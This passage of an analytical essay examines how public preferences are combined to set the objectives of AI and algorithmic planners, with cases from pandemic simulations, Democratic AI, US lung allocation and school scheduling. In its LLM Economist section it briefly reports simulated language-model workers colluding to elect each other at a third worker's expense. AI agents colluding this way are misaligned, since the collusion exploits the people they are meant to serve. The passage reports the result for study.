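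In the example, office workers and restaurant owners would both vote for 0.3 over any higher number, and office workers and people with lung disease would both vote for 0.3 over any lower number. Restaurant owners can't lower the median by misreporting their preference. They can only raise it, by reporting more than 0.3, and that would make them worse off.

So if a government needs only one number from the public, it can ask for that number, use the median and have some confidence that the answers are honest. But the median ignores how far the other answers are from it. People with lung disease could ask for 0.35 or 0.9 and the result would be 0.3 either way, even if their lives depended on the difference. Accounting for how strongly people feel would require a way to measure that and compare it between people.

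The result also depends on there being only one thing to decide. Suppose the function has weights on health, the economy and equality, and three groups each want 0.8 on a different priority and 0.1 on the other two. The median weight on every priority is then 0.1, and scaling these up to add to 1 gives each priority a third. But the health and economy groups could outvote this with weights of 0.45 on each of their priorities and 0.1 on equality, which is closer to what both want. The equality group could then offer the economy group a better deal, such as 0.1 on health, 0.6 on the economy and 0.3 on equality. For every set of weights, some pair of groups prefers another set, so majority voting never reaches a final choice.

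### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Even with a single scale from loose to strict, some people may not have single-peaked preferences. Someone might think that a half-hearted lockdown is the worst option because it ruins businesses without stopping the virus. Suppose that three equal groups rank a loose, a moderate and a strict policy as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
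|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant owners | Loose | Moderate | Strict |
| Office workers | Moderate | Strict | Loose |
| People with lung disease | Strict | Loose | Moderate |

Two of the three groups prefer loose to moderate, two prefer moderate to strict, and two prefer strict to loose. These majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the government holds the vote between loose and moderate first, loose wins, and strict then beats loose. If it starts with moderate against strict, moderate wins, and loose then beats moderate. An official who sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

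In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have, and always produces a complete and consistent ranking for the group.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
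- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting fails the first condition when the votes go in a circle. A points system avoids circles but fails the third condition, because removing a losing option can change the winner. For example, say a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. Three voters rank the policies loose, moderate, strict, and two rank them moderate, strict, loose. Moderate wins with 7 points, ahead of loose with 6 and strict with 2. But if officials drop the strict policy because it came last, loose beats moderate by three votes to two.

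Under Arrow's theorem, a government that collects only rankings in a public consultation has to give up one of the conditions, and it should say which. This doesn't mean the consultation must fail. If voters' preferences are single-peaked, the government doesn't need the first condition, and majority voting works. The government can also collect more than rankings. The utilitarian and egalitarian functions satisfy a version of the third condition because they use comparable numbers for each person's wellbeing, which Arrow's framework leaves out. But people may exaggerate when a survey asks for numbers, and one person's 0.9 may mean something different from another's.

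In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe that efforts to align AI with human values tend to combine the views of different people, often implicitly. They call this social aggregation and distinguish it from moral aggregation, which can mean combining different values. A planner that averages many people's α's does both, since each α already combines health and the economy.

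### Voting on the planner's objective

In Social Environment Design, a framework that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, participants vote on the planner's objective. The planner then designs the rules of a simulated economy to meet that objective, and the participants live under those rules for a while before voting again. The framework can limit how far the planner moves from its starting policy. It can also count the planner's own preferences in the vote, and these preferences could represent a moral principle or just a bias.

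Their example is a game in which players pick apples. If the players strip an area bare, its apples never grow back, so everyone does better if they all show some restraint. The planner taxes the apples in three brackets and shares out the revenue equally. Its objective is

η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the worst-off player),

where η is a number from 0 to 1. An extra apple for the worst-off player adds 1 to the score, and an extra apple for anyone else adds η. At η = 0.5, the worst-off player's apples therefore count twice as much as other people's.

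The formula for η averages the players' "selfishness", meaning how much each player cares about their own apples relative to those of the players they can see, although Zhang and colleagues describe the players as voting between productivity and equality. Selfishness is a poor guide to how a player would vote. A completely selfish player who picks few apples would benefit from a planner devoted to the worst-off, yet the formula counts that player's selfishness as support for total output. The researchers also draw each player's selfishness uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With hundreds of players, the average would almost always be close to 0.5, so the "vote" would hardly vary.

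The researchers released the code but reported no experimental results, since they meant the game as an illustration. They think voting on objectives could help avoid a tyranny of the majority because the framework doesn't require majority rule. But they list protecting minority views as an open problem, and leave unresolved how to get participants to report their preferences truthfully.

### A rule trained to win votes

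Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had people vote on rules they had experienced, which is easier than voting on an abstract objective. Four players played an investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of 10 or fewer. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a referee shared it out. The researchers wanted an AI referee that people would vote for.

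They compared it with three standard ways of sharing the fund. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of their 10 coins and each of the three poor players puts in all 2 of theirs. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
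| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, people can do well without contributing, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encourages contributions but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards people for how much they contribute relative to their means, but the rich player gets back less than they put in, so they have little reason to contribute.

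The researchers recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. They used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. Next they tested it on new groups of people, added the new data to the models and repeated the process. In the final tests, each group played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a last, paid set of rounds.

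The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against strict egalitarianism, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how equally the players started. It won 64.5% when everyone started with the same amount, but only 47% in the most unequal groups, where the gap between the two rules was too small to be reliable. It also won 63% against human referees who had spent about an hour learning to share out the fund and received £2 for every vote.

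Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI's rule broadly paid people according to the share of their coins they had contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It therefore reduced the initial inequality and punished free riders, which Koster and colleagues think explains its popularity.

The design of the vote avoids two problems with combining opinions. Each vote had only two options, so majority preferences could not form a cycle. Each rule's chance of being used in a group's last rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. A government choosing among dozens of tax schedules would have neither advantage.

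Maximising votes is itself an objective, and it gives no weight to how badly the losing side does, so Koster and colleagues go too far when they say that their method relieves researchers of the burden of choosing one. They acknowledge the risk of a tyranny of the majority and suggest adding protections for minorities to the planner's objective. They consider the risk less serious in their game because the poor players outnumbered the rich one whenever the players started unequal. If a poor minority faced a comfortable majority, the same training could produce a rule that kept the minority poor.

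The study is also weak evidence about what the wider public would choose. The players were users of two online work platforms in the UK and the US, and the researchers kept no personal information about them, so nobody can check how well they represented either country. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to develop policies for elected representatives to consider and reject the idea of government by AI.

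### Elections among simulated workers

In the LLM Economist, both the voters and the candidates are language models. Karten and colleagues let simulated workers choose each tax year whether to keep or replace the current tax planner. Candidates published a proposed tax schedule and their reasoning. One candidate promised lower rates in the middle brackets and a small rise above $1 million, to sound "fair to the median voter".

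The clearest case of majority exploitation among these systems is the three-worker society mentioned earlier. Two workers kept electing each other at the third's expense, though nobody had programmed them to form an alliance. With 100 workers, no such alliance lasted, and total welfare rose sharply under some planners and drifted under others.

Karten and colleagues present these as two separate runs, so the difference may not be due to the number of workers. The runs do show that faults in a vote can carry over to the planner it chooses. The objective in the three-worker run would normally have given extra weight to low-income workers, but the elections gave control of tax policy to workers who had their own interests to protect.

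Real voters might behave quite differently from the simulated workers, who all ran on the same small language model, with 8 billion parameters. The researchers gave them ages, jobs and incomes from US census data but drew each characteristic separately, so the combinations only approximated those found in real people. If young engineers want something that neither young people nor engineers generally want, the simulation could easily miss it.

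### Simulated citizens as stand-ins for real ones

If language models could reliably answer for real people, a planner could quickly consult the whole country, including minorities too small for a survey. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) credits a 2023 study with starting the field by showing that models given people's demographic details could reproduce broad patterns in US political surveys. But later studies found that the models' answers could misrepresent both the population and groups within it, and that they changed with the order and labelling of the answer options.

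In the most direct recent test, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that AI "digital twins" estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another part of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that the twins exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Pew has an interest in this result because its work is surveying people, and Deane (2026) says in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the center does not use AI to model public opinion. But researchers elsewhere report similar problems.

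According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which reviews many of these studies, simulated samples vary too little and turn groups into caricatures. This fits Pew's finding, because if everyone in a group gives its typical answer, differences within groups shrink and differences between them stand out.

When simulated citizens' answers vary too little, a planner's objective can change even if the average is right. Suppose that five members of a group want health weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.4 and the median is 0.3. If a model gives all five the average answer, the mean stays at 0.4 but the median rises to 0.4. The data also no longer show that one person wanted 0.8, perhaps because of a serious illness. A planner that consulted simulated citizens to protect minorities could therefore miss those minorities'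 preferences.

The errors are also hard to correct. *Synthetic social data* (2025) describes research in which the bias varied randomly from topic to topic. If so, a correction that works for questions about taxes may not work for questions about lockdowns. The answer can also depend on how researchers extract it. They can ask a model to state what share of a group would choose each option, or read the probabilities it assigns to the options as its next word. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines how often these two methods disagree even about a group's most likely answer.

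The review of simulated samples reports that language models come closer to real opinion when researchers train them on survey answers or base them on interviews. But those methods need detailed records from individual people, so they can't replace surveys altogether. The review also cites a study in which a standard statistical model, with no language model involved, did as well as the best simulated respondents.

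Studies also differ in how thoroughly they check the answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a comparison with the World Values Survey in five countries that looked at both averages and variation, and other work that checked only whether the simulated explanations seemed plausible. Plausible explanations are weak evidence, because language models are good at producing them even for opinions nobody holds.

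Democratic AI is a more successful use of simulated people. Koster and colleagues trained one referee on virtual players that imitated real behaviour and a second on virtual players that only maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal funds, the second referee paid mostly the poor players, the rich one stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. Real players preferred the first referee by 57% to 43%. The imitation players were useful because they were trained on data from people playing the same game, and because the researchers checked the result with a vote among real people.

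In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) distinguishes between using polls to forecast an event, such as an election result, and using them to measure what people think now. Recht is sceptical of simulated respondents but sees nothing wrong with using models for forecasts, because nobody needs to talk to voters to predict an election. An AI planner needs forecasts of how people will respond to a tax or a lockdown, and researchers can later compare these with what people do. But researchers can only check a simulated answer about how many lost incomes a life is worth by asking real people.

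Even a perfectly accurate simulation would only give the government better information. Predicting people's answers doesn't give them a say in the decision.

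## Whether consultation gives people real influence

Consultation gives people real influence only if different answers would lead to a different decision. A government could survey a perfectly representative sample, combine the answers by a rule that everyone accepts, and then do what it had already planned. The Dutch exercise of 2020 is inconclusive by this standard, because the researchers couldn't tell whether their results had affected the government.

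### The case against relying on consultation

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which developers involve people to make a system look legitimate without giving them much power over it. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Labelling data for a planner would be work, and answering a survey about how much weight it should give health would be consultation. They argue that participation as justice has to be genuine and long-term.

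Suppose a ministry asks thousands of people for their preferred health weight and gives the planner the median. The ministry still chooses which outcomes the weight applies to, which simulation predicts them and which policies the planner may consider. If the simulation leaves out lasting harm to schoolchildren, no health weight will make the planner account for it. The respondents have influenced one number, but the ministry can present the whole policy as what the public asked for.

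Organisations can also gain a lot from consultation without giving up control. In the 1970s and 80s, large US companies that made office technology often involved users in its design. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, write that this improved the products but was very unlikely to empower the users who took part. A ministry could likewise consult people to learn which lockdown rules they would break, and still make every decision itself.

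Birhane and colleagues add that people can participate only if they know they are participating. This counts against methods that infer the public's priorities from its behaviour or train simulated citizens on people's online posts. Those whose data shapes the planner this way never get a chance to object.

Delgado and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed recent projects and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. They found that the meaning of "participatory" varies enormously, and noted that it is still hard to tell how much say any given approach gives the people affected. *Participatory AI* (2025) sets the demanding goal of making AI answerable to the communities it shapes. A survey before launch can't achieve that alone, because people often learn how a policy affects them only after it has started.

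Giving people a little influence through consultation may be worse than giving them none if it makes a decision harder to challenge. A restaurant owner who objects to a closure, for example, can argue with a minister's judgement, but has less to say when the minister replies that the public chose the weights. This effect would weaken the argument, open to supporters of consultation, that even a little influence is an improvement.

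### Rights that a majority cannot trade away

Some sceptics would object even if the public controlled the whole process. In one of the hospital-capacity models described earlier, the planner got the most output by confining the least productive people, who in the example were the old. If a country voted on this plan and the young majority approved it, the plan would have a mandate but would be no fairer to the people confined. Anyone who believes in an equal right to move freely will say that the majority had no authority to approve it.

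For a planner, such a right is a hard constraint. US rules on donated organs already include limits of this kind, which hold even if breaking them would save lives. According to *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021), nobody can move up the waiting list by giving money to transplant research, and federal law forbids offering anything of value for an organ.

Not every right can be treated as absolute. In a pandemic, strict closures restrict people's right to work and move about, while loose rules endanger their right to life and health. A planner that treated all of these rights as absolute would have no policy left to choose. It is easier to guarantee that a policy won't single out a group than to guarantee everyone a good outcome. But somebody still has to decide which rights are absolute, so constraints only narrow the question of who sets the priorities.

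### The human rights assessment of the pandemic planner

Before releasing the 2021 pandemic simulation, the software company Salesforce, whose researchers had built it, commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit that advises companies. Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* lists five risks that BSR identified:

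- Policymakers may base real decisions on the simulation or on reports about it.
- People may misunderstand or ignore its limits and use it for purposes its developers did not intend.
- People may trust it too much, because a simulation has a "veneer of precision and objectivity".
- Governments may use it to justify their decisions, or adjust it until it recommends what they want.
- Others may adapt the code to new places or future pandemics without suitable data.

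As an example of the fourth risk, an official who wanted to keep bars open could try different health weights until the planner produced that policy, then publish only the last run. Consulting the public wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the official could still average the public's answers in whichever way gave the same result.

BSR linked these risks to specific rights. Officials who used the simulation to justify lighter measures could endanger people's lives and health, while those who used it to justify a lockdown could harm people's rights to work, an adequate standard of living, free movement, assembly and education. BSR also warned of discrimination if the data don't distinguish people by race, gender or age. The 2021 planner had no such data, so it could not have detected a breach of a constraint against discrimination.

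Salesforce responded by publishing the simulation's limitations and a "simulation card" that describes its data, assumptions and performance. Anyone who wants the code must give their name, email address, affiliation and intended use, and agree to a code of conduct. The public website presents the findings but has no controls for changing the trade-offs.

Leaving the controls off the website made misuse harder, but it also stopped the public from exploring other priorities. A waiter, for example, couldn't see what the planner would recommend if health had a lower weight. The restrictions on the code probably deter casual users more than a determined government, which could give an acceptable reason for wanting the code or build its own simulation.

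Salesforce's caution still seems right for this simulation, because it modeled deaths poorly and people who experimented with it might have learned things that weren't true. The argument for caution is weaker for a model that a government uses, because the people affected have a much stronger claim to see what other priorities would have produced.

### How a ranking exercise shaped the US lung score

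Under a federal contract, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the US rules for allocating donated organs. Until March 2023, it sorted lung patients into classes, partly by their distance from the donor. A patient 249 nautical miles away could rank ahead of a much sicker one 251 miles away. Since then, each lung patient has had a score out of 100, and the one with the highest score gets the first offer.

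The score adds up points for several attributes. A patient under 18, for example, gets 20 points. If a child has 3 points for urgency, an adult has 24, and they are equal in everything else, the adult ranks first by 24 to 23. Choosing the score's weights is much like choosing a social welfare function, although the score ranks patients rather than policies. The OPTN's lung committee compared different sets of weights by simulating what would happen to patients under each.

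Federal law and regulations had already set the main goals, which include putting urgent patients first, avoiding futile transplants and meeting children's needs. The committee chose the attributes in 2019. In summer 2020, it invited the transplant community to compare them in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A standard method called the analytic hierarchy process turns such comparisons into weights. If someone thinks urgency is twice as important as blood type, and blood type twice as important as distance, the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%.

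Alcorn (2020, *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*) reports that 196 people took part in the exercise and spent an average of eight minutes on it. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of participants and patients 31%. Alcorn warned the committee that this was not an opinion survey. The community weights in the table count six groups of participants equally so that hospital staff don't dominate. As printed, the weights add up to 98%.

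| Attribute | Implied by the old rules | Community | Score adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Expected survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Biology that makes matching hard | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% |
| Having donated an organ while alive | Not included | 11% | 5% |
| Closeness and ease of travel | 81% | 10% | 10% |

Analysts inferred the old weights from past decisions. The 81% weight on closeness depends on the range of distances compared, much as the health weight depended on its scale in the pandemic simulation. The 81% figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, closeness still counted most, but by a much smaller margin.

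The committee simulated ten sets of weights. Under the set it adopted, deaths on the waiting list fell from 435 to 260, and the median distance between donor and recipient rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also used machine learning to estimate how changing each weight would affect the other goals.

The ranking exercise seems to have influenced the weight for children. In the MIT analysis, children's access to transplants was good at any weight between 10% and 20%, and changed little above that. The committee chose 20%, partly because the community had made children one of its highest priorities. The committee also began counting expected survival over five years instead of one, which addressed participants' complaints that one year was too short.

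The community also wanted survival after transplant to count about as much as urgency, whereas the old formula had given urgency twice the weight. The committee agreed, although keeping the old ratio would have reduced simulated deaths on the waiting list further, to 231. But equal weights gave the best result when the simulation also counted deaths in the two years after a transplant, so it is hard to tell whether the committee chose them because of the community's views or because of the simulation.

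On other points the committee did not follow the participants. Participants wanted a weight of about 12% for people who had donated an organ while alive, but the committee chose 5%, because such people very rarely need a lung and the extra points would have come from other patients. Miller and Alcorn write that the community wanted about a quarter of the score for urgency, but the figure is 18% when all groups are counted equally. The final weight was 25%, which is closer to the 27% from the committee's own answers. OPTN (2020) notes that committee members reviewed the community's ranking before retaking the exercise, so they had at least considered it.

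The consultation mattered most where the simulations left several reasonable choices. It did not influence the goals or the list of attributes, which were already in place.

In the first year of the new system, the lung transplant rate rose by 16%, and the rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29%, according to *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. They also aren't evidence that consultation helped, because the OPTN's board had decided to move to this kind of score in 2018, well before the ranking exercise.

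### The simulation error that harmed patients with type O blood

People with type O blood can receive lungs only from type O donors, but patients with other blood types can use type O lungs too. The score is meant to compensate for this. If s is the share of donors whose blood type is incompatible with the patient's, the original formula gave the patient

5 × (100^s − 1) / 99

points. For type O patients s is 0.50, which gives 0.455 points. Blood type had a published weight of 5%, but nobody could get even half a point for it.

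The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because simulations predicted more transplants for type O patients anyway (Swanner, 2023, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*). But the simulations let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. The real system correctly blocked incompatible matches, so many of the predicted transplants could not happen.

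Transplants for type O patients fell from 308 in the three months before the new score began to 276 in the three months after, while transplants for every other blood type rose. Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants dropped from 46% to 35%.

In July 2023 the OPTN noticed the fall because the committee had planned to monitor transplants by blood type. It proposed a correction in August, allowed two weeks for public comment instead of the usual 45 days or more, and gave type O patients the full 5 points from 27 September. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that the transplant rate for type O patients then rose by 29%, but was still only about half the rate for type A patients before the correction.

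Lyden and colleagues, who all work with the registry that ran the faulty simulation, also estimated the effect of using the corrected score from the start. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, and about five fewer of them would have died waiting. But total deaths would have been the same, because patients with other blood types would have received fewer lungs. A welfare function that counted only total deaths would therefore have given the faulty and corrected scores the same value.

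Consultation did not prevent the error. Participants had given 18% of the score to biological traits that make matching hard, but they had no way to know that the committee would give type O patients so few points because of a faulty model. In public comments on the proposed score in 2021, some people even asked for blood type to count for less than height or immune sensitivity.

The later dispute also supports the sceptics' complaint about who controls the information. The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports that the OPTN put the shortfall at roughly 35 transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated that type O patients had probably lost 138 transplants because of the error. A surgeons' society complained that the OPTN had left the problem "hidden in plain sight" in the middle of a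 long report. Patients could comment on the correction, but the OPTN refused to release its analysis of what had caused the error, on the grounds that confidentiality encourages people to be candid.

Monitoring can reveal such problems only in the groups it tracks. At the committee's two-year review, a patient representative asked why the network did not track people waiting for a second transplant as a separate group (OPTN, 2025). The presenter replied that the next annual report might do so.

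### A change made before the public could comment

In November 2025, the OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on closeness and ease of travel from 10% to 15% and to cut every other weight by about 5.6%. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that more organs had gone to patients out of the official order since the 2023 reform, and that the board hoped shorter distances would simplify the process and improve compliance.

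The change can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose a local patient scores 8 points higher than a distant one on closeness, which is worth up to 10 points, but 9 points lower on everything else. The distant patient ranks first by 1 point under the old weights. If the distance scale worked the same way under the new weights, the local patient's advantage on closeness would grow to 12 points and the distant patient's lead on everything else would shrink to 8.5, so the local patient would rank first.

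The board used an emergency procedure, so the new weights took effect in May 2026, before the public comment period closed on 3 July. The lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) and the foundation's other campaign pages emphasise that the committee includes transplant recipients as well as professionals. The foundation fears more deaths among patients who are hard to match. The professional society ISHLT (2026) argues that the problem had largely resolved by the time of the vote, because out-of-order lung offers had returned to their pre-reform level. It also objects that the board acted without waiting for the extra modelling the committee had requested.

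In the 2021 simulations, raising the weight on travel from 10% to 15% increased deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 269 and cut the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles. These simulations contained the blood type error and used a different distance scale, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. A reasonable person might accept that trade-off for a simpler system that hospitals follow more reliably. But the community had settled on about 10% in 2020, and the board didn't ask again before it changed the number.

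The best evidence for the sceptics in the lung case is that one vote could override weights shaped by several years of consultation. Still, the weights were public, so patients could see exactly what they had lost and argue about it. Some organ procurement organisations, whose staff had cared more about efficiency than other groups did in 2020, also criticised the process. In comments to HRSA, LifeLink of Georgia accepted the board's authority to decide but asked it to explain why it had overruled the committee.

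### School start times in Boston and San Francisco

School districts often use the same buses for several schools, so start times affect transport costs. They also affect how much teenagers sleep and whether parents can get to work. If each of 133 schools could start at one of three times, there would be more than 10^63 possible schedules. Comparing them all would require an algorithm, but an algorithm can't determine which families' needs matter most.

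In Boston, researchers designed an algorithm to save money and make the school schedule fairer. The district liked the result but withdrew it in 2017 after families protested. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) says that the attempt failed because people felt excluded from the process. A *Boston Globe* headline, which the researcher Arthur Delarue lists in *Media Coverage*, suggests that people disliked the result itself: "Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer." Both explanations may be partly right, since a parent whose child has to start school much earlier could object even after good consultation.

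San Francisco's school district tried a different process, working with Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sebastien Martin, who describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. According to Lian's abstract for a talk on the project, officials understood the goals but couldn't solve the scheduling problem, and the researchers who could solve it didn't know enough about the goals. The team therefore built an algorithm fast enough for people to explore many schedules themselves.

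According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), district leaders could look through thousands of near-optimal schedules and see how each affected costs, community preferences and existing routines. In 2021, the district changed the start times of all 133 schools. The new schedule suits teenagers' sleep better, in line with medical advice that high schools start no earlier than 8:30, and saves more than $5 million a year on transport. In a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff the following year, a majority of elementary school families and staff approved of the changes.

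It is less clear how much power parents had. *Let's Have a Conversation* includes them among the tools' users, along with principals, administrators and transport coordinators, but INFORMS and the researchers' own summary mostly describe officials exploring the options. The case may therefore be better evidence for letting officials choose from a menu than for letting the public set the priorities. The survey came after the decision, so it measured whether people accepted the schedule rather than whether they had influenced it.

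The comparison with Boston can't prove that the interactive process made the difference, because the cities, years and schedules all differed. But it makes sense that people have more influence when they can see what is feasible before anyone decides. *Optimization Meets Participation* makes the same point about school zones in San Francisco. Planners usually ask people for their preferences before showing them workable maps, which limits how much those preferences can affect the result. The paper proposes involving people repeatedly while a language model helps generate the zones.

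*Let's Have a Conversation* likewise studies language models that let people direct an optimiser in ordinary words. Its test problem has ten schools, which can start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. A parent might say that their child's school shouldn't start before 8:30. The model could treat this as a hard constraint, which rules out 7:50 for that school, or as a penalty, which a large enough saving on buses could outweigh. If it applied the hard constraint to all ten schools, none could start at 7:50 and the buses would have to serve them in two shifts instead of three. The parent's influence depends on how the model translates the request, and the parent can't correct the translation unless the system displays it.
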